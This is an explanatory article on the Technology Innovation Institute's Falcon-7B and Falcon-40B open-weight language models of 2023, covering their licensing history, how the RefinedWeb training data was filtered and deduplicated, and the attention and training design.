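# Falcon 7B and 40B: the Technology Innovation Institute's open-weight language models of May 2023

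## What was released, under what licence, and the offer of computing power

Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B are large language models that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released in May 2023. TII is part of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. Its AI and Digital Science Research Center, which led the work on Falcon, had launched an Arabic language model, NOOR, the year before. Within a week of announcing Falcon-40B, TII claimed that the model ranked first on a public leaderboard of open models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA, and replaced its original licence.

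A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Falcon-40B has about 40 billion of them. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Falcon-40B was pretrained on one trillion tokens and the smaller Falcon-7B on 1.5 trillion.

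Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but is not very good at following instructions. In the model card *Falcon-7B* (the page describing the model on the hosting site Hugging Face), TII warned that this was a "raw, pretrained model" and that most users should train it further. For people who wanted something closer to a chatbot, TII supplied an instruct model in each size, which is the base model trained further on examples of instructions or conversations. The four models were Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-40B-Instruct.

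TII also released two models for researchers, Falcon-RW-1B and Falcon-RW-7B. TII explained in the larger model's card, *Falcon-RW-7B*, that it had trained the model on web text alone to study how well a model could perform without books or papers. It referred anyone who wanted the best performance to the main models.

All of these are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the models on their own machines and train them further. A model can be open-weight whether or not its training data and code are public.

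### The opening that LLaMA left

LLaMA was the leading language model that outsiders could run themselves in the spring of 2023, and it was far better than earlier ones. Meta had released it on 24 February in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, but gave the parameters only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Copies leaked onto the internet within about a week, so many programmers soon had LLaMA on their machines without the right to build a product on it. The restriction also applied to models that other people made from LLaMA, such as Stanford University's Alpaca.

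Companies that wanted an open-weight model for a product had some choice. On the Falcon-7B card, TII named three models as comparable: MPT-7B from MosaicML, StableLM from Stability AI and RedPajama from Together. All had around 7 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody yet offered businesses a model that could plausibly compare with the largest LLaMA, and TII wanted Falcon-40B to be that model.

TII has since made a larger claim on an undated page of its website, *Falcon 40B*, where it calls itself the first entity in the world to open-source a model for both research and commercial purposes. That is wrong, because the research collective EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B under the Apache 2.0 licence in February 2022.

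### From the announcement to the waiver

On 25 May 2023, TII announced in the press release *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B" Large Language Model* (2023) that Falcon-40B, which it had unveiled in March, was now "open source for research and commercial use". The institute contrasted this with most language models, which it said were licensed only to non-commercial users. It also invited proposals for uses of the model, with computing power as the prize.

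Four days later, on 29 May, TII announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that Falcon-40B had reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, ahead of StableLM, RedPajama and LLaMA, including the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on four tests. Three were few-shot, with 5, 10 or 25 worked examples in the prompt before the real question, depending on the test. The fourth, on truthfulness, was zero-shot, with no examples. Other researchers soon disputed some of the scores behind the ranking.

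On 31 May, six days after the original terms took effect, TII dropped the royalties and moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), it attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI".

The date Falcon-7B first appeared is less certain. The research group Epoch AI's database of models lists its release date as 24 April 2023, a month before the announcement, in the entry *Falcon-7B*. TII's *falcon-7b Commit History* (2023), the record of changes to the model's repository (its folder on Hugging Face), shows that Daniel Hesslow created the repository and uploaded the model that day.

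The upload was not necessarily a public release, because Hugging Face lets owners keep a repository private. The record of changes does not show when a repository becomes public, but later changes suggest that this one stayed private for a month. Until 24 May it did not contain a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and without one the parameters are of little use to outsiders. TII added a licence and a first description on 25 May and filled in the model card on 26 May. The larger model followed the same timetable. Hesslow set up its repository on 24 May, according to TII's *falcon-40b Commit History* (2023), and two days later a colleague made an edit labelled "Update model card for public release", according to TII's *falcon-40b / README.md Commit History* (2023).

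Falcon-7B almost certainly came out on 25 or 26 May, and Epoch AI's date is that of the first upload. MPT-7B, which Epoch AI dates to 5 May, was already out when Falcon-7B was released, and TII advertised Falcon-7B as better. Epoch AI's dates put Falcon-7B first.

The press release is also unclear about which smaller models it covers. In it, Ebtesam Almazrouei, the director of TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, referred to the release of "Falcon 40B, 7.5B, and 1.3B parameter AI models". The layer sizes that TII published for Falcon-7B give a total of about 7 billion parameters, not 7.5 billion, and TII released no main model with 1.3 billion. The two smaller figures probably refer to the research models, Falcon-RW-7B and Falcon-RW-1B, especially as Almazrouei mentioned the web dataset used to train them in the same sentence. If so, the press release did not mention Falcon-7B.

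### The first licence

On 25 May, TII attached its own licence to the models, the *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0*. TII (2023) stated at the start that it had adapted the licence from Apache 2.0, and advised users to read it carefully because it was "different to other 'open source' licenses". The licence covered six named models, the four main ones and the two for research.

Anyone could copy, change and redistribute the models for research or private use without paying. A company planning commercial use, which TII defined as any use with a reasonable expectation of revenue directly attributable to the model, had to apply in writing for permission. TII did not commit to a deadline for replying or to any grounds on which it would have to agree.

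A company that got permission owed royalties at a rate TII set in each grant, or 10 per cent if TII set none. Once a year the company had to report all the revenue it had earned from the model, but it owed royalties only on the amount above $1 million. At the default rate, a company with $3 million in such revenue would have owed $200,000. The revenue counted included money that came from the model "directly or indirectly", which is wider than the definition of commercial use. A firm whose product used Falcon in only one feature might have struggled to work out what it owed.

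TII's summary of these rules on the Falcon-7B card was misleading. TII told commercial users that they were exempt from royalties below $1 million a year and should make an agreement with the institute above that. It left out that every commercial user needed permission, however little they earned. A start-up that read only the card could have started selling a product in breach of the licence.

The licence's most far-reaching clause was its definition of "derivative work". The term ordinarily means something like a modified copy, such as a fine-tuned Falcon, but TII also included "machine learning models trained using outputs from the Falcon LLM". If a company had Falcon-40B write ten thousand sample conversations and trained its own model on them, that model was a derivative work, even if it had a different design and none of Falcon's parameters. The company needed permission to sell it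 and owed royalties on the proceeds. The definition also covered models trained on the output of a derivative work, so the obligation would have passed to a third model trained on text from the second, and to any later models trained the same way. Many developers were training models on other models' output in 2023, copying the method the Stanford group had used to train Alpaca on text from an OpenAI model. TII would probably have had trouble detecting most instances, but a careful company lawyer could not have relied on that.

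Commercial users could set their own terms for what they built, but non-commercial users who shared a modified Falcon had to do so under the same licence, unaltered. Letting other people use the model by any means counted as sharing it. Non-commercial users also had to publish their modifications in "Source" form, which TII defined to include training datasets and software. A student who fine-tuned Falcon-7B and put the result online therefore had to put the fine-tuning data online too. TII exempted itself from this rule and released its own models "in Object form only", that is, as finished models.

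Anyone who made a public statement about a derivative work had to say in it that the work "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". TII could make reasonable requests about the credit's wording and prominence.

### Whether it was open source, and what Apache 2.0 changed

TII used the term "open source" in the headline of its press release, and people who care about the term objected. TII's licence came up on the discussion forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, in a thread whose address contains the phrase "pretending to have open source".

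The complaint can be reconstructed from the Initiative's definition, which says an open-source licence may not require a royalty when the software is sold as part of a larger package, or bar anyone from using it in a business. TII charged a royalty and let no business use the models without its consent. Either restriction disqualifies the licence. The $1 million allowance does not change this, because the definition has no exemption for small firms.

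In TII's defence, the licence began with a notice about the royalties, and Falcon's terms were still much looser than LLaMA's, since a business could at least apply. The publicity is harder to defend, because TII did not mention royalties in the press release. The closest it came was a closing line about a licence "built upon the principles of open-source Apache 2.0 software", and the Abu Dhabi Media Office published a version without even that line.

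The move to Apache 2.0 on 31 May ended the argument over the licence. It removed the requirements to apply for permission, pay a royalty, publish fine-tuning data and include a credit, as well as the claim on models trained from Falcon's output. Anyone may now use, modify and sell the models without asking or paying. Those who pass the models on must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep the existing copyright notices.

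In its announcement, TII highlighted the access to patents that users get under Apache 2.0. The first licence already included a patent grant taken from Apache, but under Apache 2.0 commercial users no longer paid for it.

The announcement covered only Falcon-40B, but TII changed the smaller model's licence too. The history of the Falcon-7B files shows the switch to Apache 2.0 and the removal of the old licence on the same day, 31 May. That September, TII released the larger Falcon 180B under another licence of its own, which requires companies to get separate consent from TII before selling shared access to the model over the internet. In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), the digital-policy group Open Future criticised TII for again using the language of open source with terms that don't meet the open-source standard, though it counted Falcon-40B under Apache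 2.0 as compliant.

### What TII kept to itself

TII released the parameters of all the Falcon models and the code needed to run them, but only part of the training data. It published an extract of about 600 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, its filtered collection of web text. This is about half of the English web text used to train Falcon-7B, which came to 1,185 billion tokens by TII's own breakdown. TII did not release the books, conversations and other curated data that it had mixed in.

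TII also did not release its training code, in-house software called Gigatron. An outsider could therefore run Falcon, examine it and train it further, but could not repeat the original training or check all the data used in it. Apache 2.0 did not change this. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative adopted a separate definition of open-source AI, which requires the training code and detailed information about the data. Falcon-40B does not meet that later standard, even under its second licence.

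There was no scientific paper at first. TII wrote "Paper coming soon" in place of an evaluation on the Falcon-7B model card and referred readers to the Open LLM Leaderboard for early results. In the last days of May, the leaderboard was almost the only evidence that the models were good.

### The call for proposals

Although open weights are free to download, adapting a 40-billion-parameter model through further training takes expensive hardware. TII's offer of 25 May addressed that expense. It invited scientists, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose uses for Falcon-40B in fields such as healthcare, engineering, sustainability and coding, and promised exceptional proposals "training compute power" as a form of investment. VentureOne, ATRC's commercialisation arm, would provide the computing power to turn the most innovative ideas into products.

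The rules became somewhat clearer on 7 June, in the press release TII's *Falcon 40B* (2023). The call was open to applicants from any country and any industry. A proposal had to set out:

- the objectives, method, expected outcomes and likely impact of the project
- how it would use Falcon-40B, and in what field
- a timeline and an estimate of the computing budget
- any relevant expertise or earlier work

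The AI Cross-Center Unit, which Almazrouei said had more than 40 scientists, would assess every submission. Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of ATRC, said the council might partner with the most promising developers.

TII reported an "overwhelming response" but gave no number. It did not specify in either press release how much computing power it was offering, how its judges would compare proposals, or what it meant by "investment". Recipients of a research grant owe nothing in return, whereas an investor normally wants a share in the business, and the mention of partnerships suggests that TII wanted a share. That would also fit the change of licence. Once TII had given up royalties, a stake in companies that built on Falcon was one of the few ways left for it to earn money from the model, although TII never described the offer this way.

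TII also posted the invitation on Falcon-40B's model card, where it asked "users worldwide" for their most creative ideas and added "Take that, ChatGPT!" It removed the passage on 5 September 2023, in an edit titled *Clean-up README.md (call for proposal has ended)*.

TII does not appear to have named any winners. In January 2026, TII still reported on its Falcon-40B web page that five companies and individuals had made the shortlist and that VentureOne would provide the computing power to the winners of the final round, and it told readers to "Stay tuned!" By then AI71, a company launched by ATRC and VentureOne, had run a new call for proposals for a later model, Falcon 2 11B, again offering computing power as the prize.

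## How the training text was collected and filtered

TII needed a trillion tokens of text for Falcon-40B. It began building its data software in August 2022, according to Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the main paper on the models. At that time the best-known public English datasets held fewer than 400 billion tokens each. Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007, was the obvious source of more text. But much of the archive is spam, pornography, navigation menus and repeated text, and models trained on it unfiltered do badly.

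Many researchers thought that even cleaned-up web text was not good enough by itself, so they added curated data, which is text that people gather source by source, such as books, research papers and forum conversations. The most popular public dataset of this kind was The Pile, which EleutherAI put together from 22 sources. General web text makes up only 18 per cent of it. The main web-only alternative was C4, which Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot using simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark.

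Curation is slow because each source needs its own processing and yields limited text. Some sources also raise licensing problems. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) argued that it was better to clean web text more thoroughly. They wanted between three and six trillion English tokens, enough for models several times larger than Falcon-40B.

### From web page to training text

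The steps that produced RefinedWeb are easiest to follow by starting with 100 documents from Common Crawl.

TII first filtered pages by their addresses alone, which takes little compute. It used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mostly adult, gambling or fraudulent sites, and a score for suspicious words in the address. C4 had been filtered by searching page text for rude words, but TII avoided this because it tends to remove medical and legal pages. TII also blocked Wikipedia and other high-quality sites, since it planned to combine RefinedWeb with curated data later. About 98% of the documents remained.

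Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but TII found too many menus and advertisements in it. TII instead extracted the main text from the raw HTML with an open-source tool called trafilatura, which left 96 documents. A later test in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) supports this choice. A model trained on text extracted with trafilatura was clearly better than one trained on Common Crawl's plain text from the same archive.

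A language classifier then scored each page. TII dropped pages with no clear main language, which usually contained no natural text, and kept only English for the main dataset. This was the largest cut and left 48% of the documents. TII processed other European languages separately.

TII filtered out repetitive and malformed pages using rules DeepMind had written for its model Gopher. It first removed pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases, then pages of unusual length or with too many symbols, which are often machine-made lists of keywords. TII then deleted stray lines such as "3 comments" from the remaining pages, and dropped any page that lost more than 5 per cent of its text this way. After these steps, about 23 per cent of the original documents remained.

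These quality rules were all simple and hand-written. TII chose not to train a classifier to pick out "good" pages because it worried that the classifier would introduce biases. Even after filtering, RefinedWeb was about as toxic as The Pile when TII checked it with Perspective API, a tool that scores text for rudeness and disrespect. The check did not measure social biases.

### Removing duplicates

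Much of the remaining text was repeated, because the same licences and templates appear on thousands of sites and Common Crawl often saves the same page more than once. Repetition encourages a model to memorise passages, and larger models are more sensitive to it. TII removed near-duplicates with a technique called MinHash.

Suppose one website has the notice "This photo may not be copied without permission from Anna" and another has the same notice with "Omar" in place of "Anna". Each notice contains nine pairs of neighbouring words ("This photo", "photo may" and so on). The notices share eight of the ten different pairs in total, so their similarity is 8/10, or 0.8.

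MinHash estimates that figure without comparing the full lists. A hash function turns each pair of words into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same pair. The program keeps only the lowest number from each notice. Each of the ten pairs is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two notices' lowest numbers match if that pair is one of the eight they share, but not if it is "from Anna" or "from Omar". The chance of a match is therefore 0.8, the same as the similarity. The program repeats this with many different hash functions, and the share of matches gives a good estimate of the similarity.

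TII used runs of five words instead of pairs, and 9,000 hashes per document. Comparing every document with every other would still take far too long, so the program sorts the hashes into buckets and treats two documents as duplicates if all their hashes agree in at least one bucket. With *b* buckets of *r* hashes, the chance of catching two documents with similarity *s* is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

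The published settings seem to contain an error. In the main text of *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo and colleagues give 20 buckets of 450 hashes. With those settings, the program would catch a pair of documents with similarity 0.99 only about a fifth of the time, and almost never one with similarity 0.8. The formula in the paper's appendix fits 450 buckets of 20 hashes, which would catch a pair with similarity 0.8 more than 99 per cent of the time. TII almost certainly used the second arrangement.

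MinHash reduced the 23 documents to between 14 and 15. Finally, TII cut out passages of more than 50 tokens that were repeated exactly, such as a standard disclaimer on otherwise different pages. It normally kept the rest of the page, so the final figure of about 12 is better read as an amount of text than as a count of documents. Twelve per cent of Common Crawl still came to about five trillion English tokens.

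TII lacked the computing capacity to deduplicate the whole archive at once, so it split the archive into 100 parts, each with a slice of every snapshot, and deduplicated them one at a time. It also kept a list of the web addresses it had already used so it could remove them from later parts.

More thorough deduplication might not have improved the dataset. Penedo later moved to Hugging Face, where he and his colleagues built FineWeb. When they removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots then available, the resulting model scored far below one trained on RefinedWeb. In an old snapshot they examined, the text they had kept was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. When they deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens instead of four trillion and matched RefinedWeb's scores. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing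 very large clusters of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. If so, TII probably discarded a lot of usable text.

### Testing web text against curated text

To test whether RefinedWeb was good enough, TII trained small models of two sizes, varying only the training data within each size. The 1-billion-parameter models trained on 27 billion tokens each, and the 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion. TII measured their average zero-shot accuracy on six English tasks, such as completing sentences and answering science questions.

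| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb before deduplication | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |

Scores like these vary by chance from one training run to the next. Almazrouei and colleagues put the standard deviation at 0.69 percentage points and treated a gap of twice that size, 1.38 points, as very likely to be real. RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile is larger than that at both model sizes. Its lead over C4 is only 0.5 points at the smaller size and 0.2 at the larger, which could easily be chance.

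The test slightly overstates the significance of a gap, because both scores vary and the standard deviation of their difference is closer to one point. RefinedWeb's 2.8-point lead over The Pile at 1 billion parameters is still convincing, but its 1.9-point lead at 3 billion is less so. RefinedWeb also led when TII trained 1-billion-parameter models for longer. After 350 billion tokens, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 59.8 per cent on a wider set of tasks, compared with 57.8 per cent for the one trained on The Pile.

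TII had good evidence that web text alone could beat the most popular curated dataset on ordinary English tasks, but not that RefinedWeb was better than C4, token for token. The stronger reason to use RefinedWeb was its size. It was roughly fourteen times as large as C4, with text of at least similar quality. C4 has only about 360 billion tokens, so TII would have had to repeat it almost three times to train Falcon-40B.

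Deduplication also seems to have been more dependable than filtering. When TII applied its methods to four existing datasets, removing duplicates improved the scores on all of them, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The filtering rules improved the scores on three and slightly lowered the score on the other.

### Adding books, conversations and technical text

TII also tested whether curated data would improve a model that already had good web text. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, replacing between 1 and 100 per cent of the RefinedWeb text with books, conversations or technical documents, one category at a time.

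None of the mixtures was significantly better than RefinedWeb alone. Accuracy fell noticeably when books or technical documents made up more than half of the text. Conversations lowered accuracy the least, perhaps because they contain questions and instructions similar to those in the test tasks.

The experiment could not rule out that curated data helps, because the models were small, the test prompts were short, and there were no programming tasks. Books might help a model follow a long argument, for example, and these tests would not have detected it. Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledged these limits, and TII included some curated data anyway, hoping to make Falcon useful for a wider range of tasks. TII also added code and other European languages after finding that small amounts of either did little harm to a model's English.

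### What the two models were trained on

Falcon-40B was trained on a trillion tokens, of which about 820 billion came from RefinedWeb, although people often say that all of them did. Falcon-7B was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, of which about 1.23 trillion came from RefinedWeb.

The mistake comes from TII's model card for Falcon-40B. The card's breakdown of the training data includes the curated text in the total of 1,000B tokens. But above it, TII wrote that it had trained the model on "1,000B tokens of RefinedWeb", which it had "enhanced with curated corpora", and that sounds as though the curated text was extra. Microsoft Azure's page *tiiuae-falcon-40b* reproduces the card and opens with a ChatGPT-written summary that repeats the misleading version.

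TII has also published conflicting breakdowns. In the Falcon paper, it gave a single mixture and said that it had used the same percentages for every size of model. The model cards disagree with the paper and with each other:

| Source of text | Falcon-7B card | Falcon-40B card | Falcon paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, English | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| RefinedWeb, other European languages | 3% | 7% | 8% |
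| Books | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Conversations | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Code | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Technical documents | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The cards are probably the better guide to the two smaller models because they give token counts for each model, whereas TII designed the mixture in the paper around the 3,500 billion tokens it wanted for Falcon 180B. But the Falcon-7B card is inconsistent about languages. TII lists German and Spanish among the model's languages, then warns further down that it had trained the model "on English and French data only". The breakdown supports the warning, since French is the only non-English language in it.

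### What TII would have changed, and later research

By November 2023, Almazrouei and colleagues thought they had used too little code. They had enough to make up 10 to 30 per cent of the training text, but most of it became available only after training began, through improvements to their software. Work on the web data also finished late, in early January 2023, a month after the first training runs started. TII had found that conversations picked out from ordinary web pages improved the scores of small models, but could not collect them in time to prioritise them.

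The team also came to doubt its rule against repeating any source. TII had adopted the rule to stop the models from memorising text, but it limited small collections to a small part of the mixture. Later research suggested that up to four passes over the same text do little harm. For future models, the team recommended using much more code and possibly repeating text that resembles the tasks users want the model to do.

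Developers have since returned to specialised sources, at least for mathematics and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a training corpus that combines general text with dedicated mathematics and code collections. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that the best ratio of web text, books and other material may depend on the test and the size of the model. TII could not have detected this in its mixing experiment, which used one model size and a few similar tasks.

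The web text itself has also improved, partly through the kind of classifier that TII avoided. In the FineWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues used one to select educational pages, and models trained on those pages did much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. TII had blamed Falcon's weak MMLU scores on its heavy use of web text. The FineWeb result suggests that the choice of web pages was at least part of the problem. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), researchers improved their models by mixing original web text with an equal amount of machine-rewritten text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses duplication as a sign of quality. The researchers kept Arabic documents that appeared in more than one web dataset, since these had presumably passed several teams' filters, and got better results than with a dataset filtered by a quality model.

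In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) questioned whether developers should filter training text at all. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, including one made with an imitation of TII's RefinedWeb rules that kept 13 per cent of the text. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. The amount of training needed rises steeply with the size of the sample. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about four million times what TII used to train Falcon-40B.

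## How the models were designed and trained

In TII's tests, better training text clearly improved small models, while changes to their internal design hardly affected their scores. Almazrouei and colleagues therefore designed Falcon mainly to be cheap to train and run. They used a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and closely followed two earlier ones, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Falcon's form of attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier parts of a text, affected the cost of running the models more than any other design choice.

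### Attention and the key-value cache

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers, 32 in Falcon-7B and 60 in Falcon-40B. In the sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", the numbers for "it" are of little use until attention adds some information about the glass.

In each layer, the model calculates three shorter lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the keys for "it" and every earlier token. The better the match, the more weight a token gets. The model then averages the values using these weights. If "glass" has a weight of 0.7, its value makes up 70 per cent of the result.

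For a query *q*, the weight of token *j* is

exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *q*·*k*ⱼ means multiplying each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of each of these two lists. The denominator sums over all the tokens so far, which makes the weights add up to 1.

Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in separate "heads". One head might link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their subjects. Falcon-7B has 71 query heads in each layer and Falcon-40B has 128. In both models, each query, key and value vector is a list of 64 numbers.

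A model generates text one token at a time. Every new token needs a new query, but the keys and values of the earlier tokens stay the same, so the model keeps them in memory instead of recalculating them. This store is the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. With the original form of attention, in which every query head has its own keys and values, Falcon-40B would have 128 key-value heads. The keys and values for a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest used in training, would take up 2 × 60 × 128 × 64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 4 GB.

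Every user needs a separate cache. Falcon-40B's parameters occupy about 80 GB at 2 bytes each, so a server with two 80 GB chips has roughly 80 GB left, enough for about 20 full-length conversations at 4 GB each. Other models of the time had the same problem. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated that one full-length request to OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, needs 1.6 GB of cache. Even a chip with nothing else in its memory could handle only a few tens of such requests at once.

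The number of users who fit in a batch matters because the chip has to read all the parameters from memory for each new token, and a single reading can serve every user in the batch. With room for only 20 users, each accounts for a twentieth of that work.

### Sharing keys and values

The standard way to shrink the key-value cache was multiquery attention, which Shazeer, then at Google, proposed in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019). All the query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, so the cache shrinks by a factor equal to the number of heads.

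Shazeer was mainly concerned with speed. Chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, and generating text requires a lot of fetching. He showed that for ordinary attention, the amount of memory traffic per calculation grows roughly in line with *n*/*d* + 1/*b*, where *n* is the length of the text, *d* is now the width of the model (the length of its main list for each token) and *b* is the number of texts in the batch. The first term comes from reading the caches and the second from reading the parameters. A bigger batch reduces the second term but not the first, because each text has its own cache. Multiquery attention divides the first term by the number of heads.

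In Shazeer's test on a small translation model with eight heads, sharing cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and the translation quality score fell from 26.7 to 26.5. He had widened other parts of the network to make up for the parameters lost by sharing. Using fewer or smaller heads instead reduced quality more.

Only Falcon-7B uses multiquery attention in the strict sense, with all query heads sharing one set of keys and values. Falcon-40B was too big for one chip, so TII split every layer across eight chips, with 16 query heads on each. With a single shared set of keys and values, either each chip would have to keep a copy and constantly synchronise it with the others, or one chip would have to do the calculation and send the results to the rest. TII instead gave each chip its own set, making eight key-value heads in total. This took no more memory than copying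 a single set onto all eight chips.

This intermediate form is now usually called grouped-query attention, the name used by a Google team led by Joshua Ainslie that proposed it independently in 2023. Almazrouei and colleagues call it multigroup. TII's model card for Falcon-40B, which Microsoft Azure reproduces, lists the attention as "multiquery" and mentions the separate keys and values in a later note, so the 40B is often described as a multiquery model.

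The formula gives these cache sizes for 2,048 tokens at 2 bytes per number:

| Model | Key-value heads | Cache | Cache if every query head had its own keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1 | 17 MB | 1.2 GB (71 heads) |
| Falcon-40B | 8 | 250 MB | 4 GB (128 heads) |

When each conversation's cache takes 250 MB instead of 4 GB, a two-chip server can hold about 320 conversations instead of 20. Falcon-40B also needs less than a sixth of the cache of OPT-13B, a model a third of its size.

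### What sharing cost in quality

TII trained small models on The Pile with different numbers of key-value heads to test how using fewer heads would affect accuracy. It measured zero-shot accuracy on nine tasks, and separately on three of them whose scores vary little by chance.

| Model and tasks | One key-value head | Eight | One per query head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, nine tasks | 48.5% | 48.6% | 49.2% |
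| 1 billion parameters, three tasks | 42.6% | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| 3 billion parameters, nine tasks | 52.7% | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, three tasks | 48.6% | 50.1% | 49.8% |

TII treated a gap of 2.2 points on the nine tasks, or 0.8 on the three, as very likely to be real. By that standard, only the larger model with a single head clearly lost accuracy, falling 1.2 points on the three tasks. Eight heads did about as well as the full set. The models' error in predicting text from The Pile, a more sensitive measure, rose slightly with either form of sharing. Some of the loss is due to the models being smaller, because TII did not replace the parameters that sharing removes.

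A longer test of the whole Falcon design, again with a single key-value head, had a similar result. After training on 350 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model with the new design scored 56.6 per cent on the nine tasks, against 57.8 per cent for a more conventional one. Almazrouei and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the missing parameters. According to Falcon-7B's model card, TII made the whole network somewhat wider to compensate.

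These results support giving Falcon-40B eight key-value heads much better than they support giving Falcon-7B one. TII set the number of key-value heads equal to the number of chips that shared each layer. Falcon-7B was small enough not to need its layers split, so it got one head, the setting that had done worst in the 3-billion-parameter test. With eight heads, its cache would have been about 134 MB, still only a ninth of the full size.

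After Falcon-7B scored slightly below Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, Almazrouei and colleagues suspected that their choice of a single key-value head of size 64 was "a very aggressive configuration". The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it, because LLaMA-2 7B also had about 30 per cent more training compute and different training text. To settle the question, they would have had to train a second Falcon-7B with more key-value heads.

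### Attention in later open models

Grouped-query attention has since become the usual starting point for open-weight models. Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads. Developers have found other ways to save memory. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025, every other layer attends to only the last 128 tokens, so those layers need very little cache. Trinity Large, which the American company Arcee AI released in January 2026, also mixes short-range and full-range layers. DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 instead use multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it.

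Software for running models has improved too. Kwon and colleagues found that older programs reserved cache space for the longest possible text, so only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory held anything useful. Their program, vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as a text grows. This is now the standard method, according to *GraniKV* (2026), a paper on models that work in teams, though the cache still takes up most of the memory in large commercial systems, partly because texts are longer. At 128,000 tokens, even Falcon-40B's reduced cache would need almost 16 GB per user.

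### The other design choices

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a separate way to represent position. TII used rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between them depends on how far apart the tokens are. The main alternative, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, and takes less computation. Rotary encoding scored 0.8 points higher on the nine tasks at 1 billion parameters, but the two tied at 3 billion. TII chose rotary encoding anyway, in line with other large models, and wrote its own code to speed it up. The choice also made it easier to extend the models to longer texts after training.

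Each layer of a transformer also has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. This block normally works on the output of attention. In Falcon, attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel on the same input, and the model adds their results. This arrangement first appeared in the open model GPT-J. It lets chips that share a layer combine their results once per layer instead of twice, and TII found no measurable loss of quality.

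TII decided against SwiGLU, a more elaborate feed-forward block that both PaLM and LLaMA use. SwiGLU doubles the intermediate results that a chip must store during training, and TII was using chips with only 40 GB of memory. In a test at 1 billion parameters, SwiGLU made no difference to accuracy. The test may have understated SwiGLU's benefit, since TII reused training settings from GPT-3 without adjusting them. Most later open models, including Qwen3, have used SwiGLU.

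### The training runs

TII trained both models on Amazon's cloud with 384 Nvidia A100 chips, eight to a machine. The 40B run started in December 2022 and took two months. The 7B followed in early March 2023 and took about two weeks. TII saved money by choosing the 40 GB version of the chip and fairly slow connections between machines, with 50 gigabits per second per chip compared with 200 in the best clusters.

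The cheaper hardware made it harder to fit the model in memory. Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. For every parameter, TII's software stored 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 16 for the optimiser, the part of the program that makes the adjustments. At 20 bytes per parameter, a single copy of the 40-billion-parameter model needed 800 GB, the combined memory of 20 chips.

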